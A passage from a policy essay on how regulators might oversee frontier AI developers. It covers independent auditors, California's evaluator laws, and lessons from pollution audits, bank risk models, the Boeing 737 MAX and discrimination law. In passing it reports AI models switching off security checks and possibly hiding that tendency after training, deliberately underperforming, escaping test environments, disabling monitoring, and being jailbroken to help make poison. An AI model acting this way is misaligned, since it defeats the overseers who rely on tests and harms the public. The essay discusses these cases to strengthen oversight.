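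The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, a regulator can't tell from an empty dissent section in a safety case whether everyone agreed or nobody dared to object. To find out, it would have to talk to staff confidentially, and it would need the legal power to protect those who talk.

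## Independent evaluators and auditors

The developer chooses what goes into a safety case, and employees who disagree with it may be afraid to say so. A regulator may therefore want an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a model or checks a developer's safety claims. Evaluators can repeat the developer's test, check that the developer did what it said it would do, or judge whether the test was the right one.

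Take the company that released its model because none of 300 recorded attack prompts worked. An evaluator can repeat the test with the same prompts, or check compliance by reading the logs to confirm that the company ran all 300 on the version it released. Both checks can catch mistakes and lies, but neither can show the regulator whether a fixed list was good enough, which is what the experts disagree about. To find that out, an evaluator has to judge the method, perhaps by having skilled people attack the model for two weeks and seeing what the list missed.

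An evaluator can't do this if it has to grade the company against the company's own criteria, as auditors in Illinois will.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should choose their own metrics and decide what counts as success or failure. They also concede that there is not yet a detailed set of audit criteria that everyone accepts. An auditor who sets its own criteria is therefore also making a disputed choice. This is still better than leaving the choice to the developer, because the auditor has no product to launch, but regulators shouldn't treat the auditor's choice as settled science.

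### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to trust the company. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides |
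| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety cases, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about every model, with authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception; weaknesses that the whole industry shares |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several separately chosen audit teams | Completely new ways to cheat |

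They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 weren't feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would have a bigger role if governments followed this advice.

The levels mainly measure how sure an auditor can be that it has seen everything relevant and that nobody has deceived it. They are much less informative about whether a method works. Even at level 3, Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques as a remaining uncertainty. In the case of the model that switched off security checks until training penalised it for doing so, an auditor with full access could confirm that the model then passed 3,000 tests, and still not know whether the training had removed the tendency or hidden it.

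Deeper access helps resolve factual disputes. At level 2, for example, auditors can remove every safeguard and look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. Auditors also need access to more than one model. Otherwise, they could correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its staff use.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in secure environments where the company can't watch the tests, since it could train on any questions it saw. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This rule is sensible because without it, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse than to cooperate.

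### Who chooses, pays and gives access today

For now, developers mostly choose their own evaluators, negotiate confidential contracts with them, and decide how long they can test a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that, for the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit the time it had. An evaluator with four days can run 300 prompts but not a two-week attack by a human team, so a developer that sets the timetable also partly chooses the method.

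Evaluators that refuse payment can still depend on developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said in one report that its free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and it did the work with a model from the same family as the attackers. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties to the companies, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

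The pressure on evaluators may be hard to see in any single report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they avoid saying as a result. An evaluator could give in to this pressure without falsifying anything, for example by leaving out doubts about whether the developer chose the right test. Such doubts are a matter of judgement, so it would be hard to prove that the evaluator had withheld them.

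Evaluators with closer access to a developer can also have closer business ties to it. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. The arrangement could solve the problem of tests that last only four days, but a regulator should ask what Accenture could lose if its evaluators judge Anthropic harshly.

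Even a government evaluator with its own budget and staff needs the developer's permission to test a model before launch. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the UK AI Security Institute test it, although it gave access to similar American organisations. The model went only to approved partners, but its relaxed safeguards made outside testing more valuable. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that British officials fear American companies are becoming protectionist. Anthropic hasn't explained its decision, and nothing suggests that it was avoiding an unwelcome result.

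Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge that President Trump unveiled at a meeting with industry leaders. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and evaluators told NPR that the field has no common standards for how they work with companies. A company could plausibly meet the pledge's terms by choosing one evaluator it favors and allowing only four days for the assessment.

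### California's rules for evaluators

SB 813, one of two laws on evaluators that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use and be able to identify suitable ones for assessing a model's risks. The law is thus designed for evaluators that choose their own tests, but developers don't have to hire one. Evaluators may take payment from the companies they assess as long as it doesn't depend on the result, though those that want to be hired again would still have a reason to please the company.

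The other law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of a company's compliance with state law. They may not look for a job with the company during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law apparently lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

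Newsom's September order also told state agencies to speed up both laws. The outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on the resulting November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which goes much further than SB 813. The report would make testing mandatory. Licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News reports. The state could revoke the licence of any organisation that lacked independence or expertise.

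If the legislature agrees, evaluators will choose the tests instead of developers. But a developer that can choose its evaluator can still choose its method if, for example, one licensed organisation uses a fixed list of prompts and another uses human attackers. The report suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluators to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. For disputed methods, this may be the most important of the recommendations on auditors.

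### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, often less than the measurements cost to take.

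Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed the rules for the other 233 in several ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
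- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places in the plant, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules.

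| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. Auditors' readings often fell in this range because many auditors were making up numbers that looked legal but not suspiciously good. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

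Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because water pollution fell by 0.30. Air pollution fell less, and the change was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed.

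More frequent government inspections seem to have had less effect. A companion report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a parallel trial that doubled inspections from about two a year to four. In a preliminary analysis, the extra inspections had no significant effect on pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They argue that the parts support one another. Repeat readings would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work, and neither would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the measurements. Pay for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but the researchers had no comparison group for that change alone.

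### What carries over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, but many didn't measure it or didn't report what they found. The experiment is therefore good evidence about evaluators who repeat a developer's test or check its compliance, and California would have good reason to assign evaluators and pay them centrally for that work. But the experiment probably overstates how much AI evaluators' findings would change under such a system. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results, and Apollo and the UK institute both published findings about Astra that were unfavorable to OpenAI.

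Central payment looks fairly easy to copy. Ten level-2 audits a year at $1 million each would cost $10 million, which companies that spend billions on research could fund through a levy. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. She compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

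A pool would also help with the small number of clients, a problem that Gujarat didn't have. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator that divided its time equally among seven frontier developers would get 14% of its income from each. If the money came from a pool, no single developer could withdraw it.

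Evaluators are also scarce, with only a few dozen worldwide, estimates Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes outside verification of AI. Gujarat had a similar number of audit firms in the first year, 42, but any of them could measure any of the plants. A laboratory that tests for biological risks can't replace a team that tests for hacking, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates, some of them with friends at the company.

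Random assignment also works less well when honest evaluators disagree. Suppose that 30% of qualified evaluators would accept the 300 prompts as an adequate test. A company that chooses its own evaluator can always find one of them. With random assignment, its chance of approval falls to 30%, which stops the shopping but leaves the release to luck. If the company can resubmit the same case to a new evaluator after each refusal, its chance of approval within three attempts is

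$$1-0.7^3\approx 66\%.$$

A regulator that assigns evaluators at random should therefore refuse a second draw unless the company has changed something.

Repeat checks have a similar problem. A second evaluator who used the same 300 prompts would agree with the first, and both would miss the same attacks. If the second used human attackers instead, the two might disagree even if both were careful. Paying evaluators to match the repeat check would push them all towards the checker's preferred method.

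A better measure of accuracy might be what happens after release. Each evaluator could state the probability that someone will publicly defeat the model's refusals within 90 days. If one evaluator says 10%, another says 60%, and someone defeats the refusals, the evaluators' squared errors are $(1-0.1)^2=0.81$ and $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. Over many releases, the scores would show whose methods predict real failures, and the pool could pay evaluators based on their scores. This wouldn't work for catastrophes, because they are too rare to score and too harmful to wait for.

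### Panels of opposed experts

When a method is disputed, a regulator could appoint a panel that includes someone who thinks the method is adequate and someone who thinks it isn't. Some existing ideas include parts of this approach. Brundage and colleagues' highest level of audit would use several teams with no shared dependencies. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter suggesting that companies give multiple groups the same access as their own safety staff. The working groups under SB 813 must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but they will help write standards, not examine particular models.

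Independent teams don't necessarily disagree. If 30% of evaluators accept the 300 prompts, two teams chosen at random will both accept them 9% of the time, and the regulator won't learn of the dispute. A panel chosen because its members disagree would always reveal it.

The panel's members should write down, before anyone runs a new test, what result would change their minds. The critic of the 300 prompts might agree to accept them if human attackers failed for two weeks, and the defender might agree to give them up if the attackers succeeded with a trick that wasn't on the list. The regulator would then have a test that both sides had accepted in advance, so neither could easily dismiss the result.

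The two might find no such test for the model that may have hidden its habit of switching off security checks. The regulator would then have to rely on a protection that works whichever side is right, such as requiring engineers' approval before the model switches off any check.

Nobody seems to have tried such a panel on a frontier model. A developer that helped to choose its critic might choose a weak one, so the regulator should pick people who have already defended their positions in public. A critic might also never be satisfied. It would help to require critics to name a specific failure and a way to look for it with each objection, and the regulator could give less weight to objections that lack these. A panel also uses two or three scarce evaluators where one might do, so it makes sense only when the risk of severe harm depends on the disputed step. In Europe, the AI Office could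 draw the members from its Scientific Panel.

The panel should report what its members agree on, what they still dispute, and how much harm would follow if each side turned out to be wrong. It shouldn't settle the matter by a vote, because with one supporter, one critic and a third member to break the tie, the result would mostly reflect who chose the third member.

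## What happened when other regulators relied on companies' own methods

Regulators have let banks estimate their own risks, an aircraft maker check its own designs, and factories and juice makers write their own safety plans. American courts also came to rely on employers' internal procedures in discrimination cases. How well each arrangement worked depended mostly on whether the company knew more than the regulator, whether anything checked the company's bias, whether anyone could measure the results, and whether a minimum standard applied regardless of the company's method.

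### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks usually prefer to hold little capital, so regulators set a minimum. Under the first Basel agreement of 1988, an international standard, a bank needed €8 of capital for an unsecured €100 loan to a company, even if the company was close to bankruptcy. That gave banks a reason to make riskier loans, which earned more interest but required no more capital.

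The second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and the regulators' formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. For an unsecured €100 loan, the bank needs about €5.19 of capital if its estimate is 0.38% and about €6.09 if it is 0.54%. The same small cut in the estimate reduces the requirement most for the safest borrowers.

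Before a model could affect a bank's capital requirements, the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years and shown that it worked. The bank then had to validate the model every year. Supervisors reviewed the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters in total.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults. They used the German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, the 45 that adopted the new approach made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved these banks' models in stages, so for several years a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans and on the fixed charge for others. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups of loans.

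| Year | Estimate affects capital: predicted | Estimate affects capital: defaulted | Fixed charge: predicted | Fixed charge: defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The banks' estimates of default risk were too low in every year for loans where the estimates affected capital, and about right or too high for the other loans. The two groups of loans could have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed both from a bank whose estimates affected capital and from one whose estimates didn't. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower.

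The banks did have better information. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, but they underestimated overall risk. In terms of the earlier delegation model, the banks had a small random error and a large bias.

Several findings suggest that the low estimates were deliberate. Banks with little capital to spare gave lower estimates for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks did. The gap between estimated and actual default rates was also widest where a low estimate reduced required capital the most. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, they reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks also charged more interest on loans whose estimates affected capital than on other loans, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%. This suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they had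 told the supervisor, though the interest data cover only a small share of the loans.

Banks could also have underestimated risk without meaning to mislead anyone. If a bank's model is too optimistic about a borrower, the bank will offer better terms than its rivals and win the loan, so it will end up with many borrowers its model misjudges. Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud and accept that this may have happened too, but it doesn't explain the higher interest rates.

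Supervisors missed the problem because it was hard to detect. The error was worse for loans made after the reform, and banks didn't arouse suspicion by cutting their default estimates for existing borrowers once a model won approval. Supervisors also examined models one at a time and didn't see the loans' interest rates. For a model covering 200 of the safest loans, the bank's figures implied about one default every eight years, but the real rate was about one a year. A supervisor would have needed several years of data on that model to be confident that something was wrong.

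Behn and colleagues calculated how much more capital the banks would have needed for the unsecured part of their loans if the formula had used actual default rates. The last column shows what the old flat 8% charge would have required for the same loans.

| Default probability the bank reported | Capital from banks' estimates (€bn) | Capital from actual defaults (€bn) | Flat 8% charge (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
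| Up to 0.1% | 10.8 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 5.8 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 8.0 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Above 1.1% | 21.1 | 22.3 | 12.5 |
| All loans | 45.6 | 80.3 | 80.2 |

The banks' own estimates left them €34.7 billion short, which is 76% of the capital they were required to hold. The crude flat charge that the models replaced would have got the total almost exactly right. That match is partly luck, and the charge would have been too high for the safest loans and far too low for the riskiest. But supervisors set minimum capital largely so that banks can survive losses, and for that purpose the total matters a great deal. Behn and colleagues don't claim that the reform did more harm than good, since the banks that adopted it also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

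Regulators later took back some of the discretion. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision conceded in *Finalising Basel III* (2017) that banks had an incentive to minimise their reported risk. It set minimum values for the default estimates and stopped banks from using their own models for some risks, including losses from misconduct and failed internal systems. It also introduced an "output floor". A bank can still benefit from a good model, but its total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

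If this floor had applied to the German loans alone, with the old flat charge as the standard method, it would have required about €58 billion of capital and closed just over a third of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because the real floor applies to a bank's assets as a whole and uses newer standard weights, but it shows that a floor can limit bias without removing it. Countries had applied an earlier floor inconsistently.

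The correction has been slow. Under the 2017 timetable, the floor was to start at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% in 2027, but the committee's oversight body later delayed both dates by a year. The full 72.5% will apply only in 2028, 21 years after Germany let banks use their models. By October 2025, the floor was in effect at its lower starting levels in around 80% of the committee's member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Basel Committee reports further progress on Basel III implementation* (2025).

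American regulators want to go further. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a plan to withdraw the model-based approaches for the largest banks. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, banks would no longer use internal models for loan losses and operational failures but would keep them for trading risk, where constantly changing prices provide plenty of data.

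### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on employees of aircraft makers to do part of its certification work. They check designs on the agency's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing had a unit of these employees when it developed the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

Boeing had given the MAX new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies only to catastrophic failures, which no single fault may cause. For a "major" failure, which makes the crew's work harder but leaves them in control, the limit is about one in 100,000.

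Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds, though most had never heard of the software. The classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. Because Boeing's judgement about pilots determined which FAA limit applied, the strict public limit on catastrophic failures had no effect.

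Boeing had evidence against that judgement. Fortune (2020) reported that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful by extending it to low speeds and letting it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design.

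The US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's assessment in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making MCAS push the nose down. But it hadn't simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings in the cockpit. The pilots in the crashes had to work out what was wrong amid a confusing set of alarms that the pilots in the simulator never faced.

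A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported the same year that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Boeing had spread the information across different documents and groups of FAA staff. The officials who reviewed the hazard assessment had incomplete information about the software they were approving.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and the crews couldn't stop it from repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

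The House transportation committee investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the five causes it identified were pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among employees acting for the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. In earlier findings quoted by Good Morning America, the committee accused Boeing of playing down MCAS to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its views on motives deserve some caution, but the two technical reviews support its main points about faulty assumptions and weak oversight.

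Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems, including any that can act without a command from the crew. For a critical new design feature, the FAA must itself check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the rest of the review.

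Congress kept delegation but ended it for the step that had failed on the MAX. Keeping it seems sensible, since Boeing knew far more about the aircraft than the FAA did. It is less clear whether the new protections for employees work. An expert panel set up under the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't eliminated them, partly because managers could still affect these employees' pay.

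### Safety plans for toxic chemicals and fruit juice

Companies' own methods have worked better where officials required planning and someone could count the results. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied 14 American states whose laws required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. The laws didn't tell plants what to change. Because states adopted these laws at different times, and some never did, she could compare plants under a planning law with similar plants elsewhere.

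Toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants that had to plan than at other plants. The difference lasted for about six years after a law took effect and then faded. Perhaps plants made the cheap reductions under their first plans and had few left to make, or perhaps managers began to treat the plan as a form to fill in. Regulators would need stricter requirements in the first case, but better inspections might be enough in the second.

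The plants knew far more about their own production processes than regulators did, and many had a financial reason to waste fewer chemicals. But they reported their own releases, and only had to do so if they used more than a certain amount of a chemical. In a later paper, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent fall in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below this threshold and stopped reporting. The estimate covers one state and doesn't overturn her earlier finding, but it makes the size of the effect less certain. Given what the auditors in Gujarat did with their readings, a regulator should want some independent measurements as well.

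*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes and found effects on plants' toxic releases, which adds to Bennear's evidence that such programmes can work.

Food safety has a more reliable measure of harm, because doctors and health officials, not the companies, count illnesses. After several outbreaks linked to juice, the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule in 2001 that required juice makers to identify and control hazards in their own processes, much as meat plants must. The rule applied to larger companies from January 2002 and to smaller ones later, according to Food Safety Magazine.

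Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used federal data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one group with the change in another that the rule didn't affect. The estimate covers only illnesses that health officials would have recorded, because official outbreak data miss many individual cases.

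Planning may not account for all of the improvement. The rule also required processors to reduce the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, according to a statement from the food processors' trade association in Just Food, so companies could choose only how to meet that standard. The association had wanted regulators to require pasteurisation or an equivalent treatment for all juice, which it thought would work better than planning. Industries sometimes prefer that regulators require a particular method, especially one that most of their members already use.

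Of these arrangements, only the juice rule met all four conditions reasonably well. Processors knew their own equipment, inspectors could check their records, health officials counted illnesses, and the rule set a numerical minimum. The study can't show which condition mattered most.

### When courts counted compliance structures

American courts showed a different kind of deference. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, employers created grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal performance reviews. Some of these protected workers, but others had little effect in practice. The law didn't specify which structures would be enough to comply, so employers and their advisers largely worked that out.

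In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues examined how judges treated these structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between mentioning a structure, treating it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and inferring from its mere existence that the employer hadn't. They counted only the last as deference.

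Suppose a worker claims that her manager denied her a promotion because of her sex, and the employer points to its grievance procedure. A judge who defers treats the procedure as a sign of fair treatment, without asking who decides the complaints, how many succeed, or whether people who complain lose their jobs.

Edelman and colleagues found that this kind of deference became more common over time. It was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal claim required judges to assess something they couldn't observe directly. The second condition is particularly relevant to AI because regulators can read a safety framework much more easily than they can tell whether a model is safe.

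In a 2015 follow-up, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such structures. This doesn't prove that the deference caused the wins, since employers with elaborate procedures may have had better lawyers or stronger cases. The follow-up used the same set of opinions, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier findings. But the basic pattern is plausible and doesn't require bad faith. Employers adopted what looked responsible, others copied them, and judges then took common practice as evidence of what the law required.

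All four conditions were only weakly met here. Employers knew more than judges about how their procedures worked, but judges who checked only whether a procedure existed didn't learn what employers knew. Nothing checked employers' bias, nobody had a reliable measure of discrimination, and procedures had no minimum standard to meet. Under California's framework law, officials could similarly come to treat a framework that covers all ten required topics as evidence that the developer's methods are adequate. To avoid this, they should ask when the framework last changed a decision. A developer that has never delayed or restricted a model because of its framework may have been lucky, or the framework may have little effect on its decisions.

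### Judging methods when the worst harm is rare

In 2008, the capital banks had to hold against 51,332 loans depended on their own estimates. Those estimates implied about 785 defaults, but about 1,570 occurred. Bad luck could explain one such year, because borrowers tend to default together in a recession, but it could not easily explain five years of similar errors.

Catastrophes caused by AI provide nothing comparable. Suppose a developer estimates that each of its models has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the true chance is one in 100. If ten such models are in use for five years and the risks are independent, the chance that nothing happens is

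$$0.999^{50}\approx 95\%\quad\text{if the developer is right,}\qquad 0.99^{50}\approx 61\%\quad\text{if it is wrong.}$$

The developer could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten and still probably go five years without an incident. German banks were wrong by almost as much about their safest loans, but researchers could detect the error from ordinary lending records.

Bank regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. In *Finalising Basel III*, they concluded that banks can't reliably model loans to borrowers that rarely default, so they restricted banks' use of their own models for loans to large companies and financial institutions. The American plan to keep banks' own models only for trading risk follows similar logic, since it allows them where bad ones can be detected from the data.

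An AI regulator could similarly let developers use their own methods for common failures, such as a coding agent exceeding its permissions, where officials can compare forecasts with what happens after release. A developer's estimate that a rare disaster is unlikely shouldn't justify lighter safeguards, because no one could tell whether the estimate was biased.

The output floor would be harder to copy. Bank regulators could set it at 72.5% of the result from a standard method because that method already existed. AI regulators have no standard measure of a model's total risk, so their floor would have to require specific conduct, such as a minimum amount of outside testing or human approval for certain actions. A floor can also fail if the company's own ratings determine when it applies. Boeing's duties on the 737 MAX depended on how it rated a failure of MCAS, and several AI developers apply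 stronger safeguards only once they rate a model as highly capable. For the most severe risks, someone other than the developer should assign the rating, or at least check the assumptions behind it.

Behn and colleagues caught the bias by comparing different banks' assessments of the same borrower, and a similar comparison might work for AI even without any disasters to count. A regulator could have several developers apply their own safety tests to the same set of models, including each other's. If every developer's tests rated its own model the safest, the regulator would have good evidence of bias without knowing which model actually was safest. The companies would be reluctant to give competitors access to their models, so a government institute might have to run the tests for them.

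The other technique was to compare the estimate a bank gave its supervisor with the interest rate it charged, which the bank had its own reasons to get right. Developers also make decisions that reveal what they believe. If a company tells the regulator that a model almost never tampers with software but won't give the model access to the company's training code, the regulator should ask why, but it shouldn't punish the company for a restriction that may just be prudent.

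Regulators can also use warning signs in place of some of the missing outcome data. A Boeing pilot's 10-second reaction was recorded six years before the first crash and would have been enough to challenge the assumption behind the hazard rating. AI developers have similar records of agents that left their test environments or switched off monitoring. A regulator could require a developer to report any result that contradicts an assumption in its safety case, even if no one was hurt, and to stop relying on that assumption until it can account for the result.

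## How courts judge a choice between disputed methods

Regulators can object to a developer's method before it fails, but courts usually see it after someone has been hurt and each side has found qualified experts to support its position. Judges have handled such disputes for decades, mostly in medical malpractice cases, but the different rules they apply can lead to opposite results on the same facts.

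Consider the company that released its model because none of 300 recorded attack prompts worked. A man gets past the model's refusals with a long, patient conversation unlike any of those prompts, and the model helps him make a poison that injures 30 people. The victims sue the company. Suppose that 30% of qualified evaluators consider a fixed list of prompts an adequate test, that most frontier developers use one, and that a team of human testers would have had a 75% chance of finding the weakness in two weeks.

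### What the victims have to prove

The victims would probably sue for negligence, which means causing harm by taking too little care. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty to be careful, that it fell below the standard of care, and that this caused their injuries. The standard of care is the conduct the court requires of someone in the company's position.

Causation may be difficult to prove. Courts often hesitate to blame one party for another's deliberate crime, but here the company foresaw this kind of crime, which is why it trained its model to refuse such requests. The victims must also show that a better test would probably have prevented the poisoning. They can normally do so if the better test had a 75% chance of finding the weakness and the company would then have fixed it. If the chance were 45%, they would usually lose even if the company's test was careless.

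The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for the standard of care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A precaution is required if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B<P\times L.$$

If the human team costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $500 million poisoning from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, it prevents an expected loss of $250,000, so skipping it is negligent. The company may reply that a two-week delay would also have cost it $5 million in sales, which would make the burden far larger than the benefit. A court should be slow to accept that whole figure. If customers buy from a rival in the meantime, the rival gains much of what the company loses, and the delay costs society much less than $5 million.

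The larger difficulty is that experts who disagree about the test also disagree about $P$. A judge who can't estimate $P$ often looks instead at what the experts accept.

### Bolam and Bolitho

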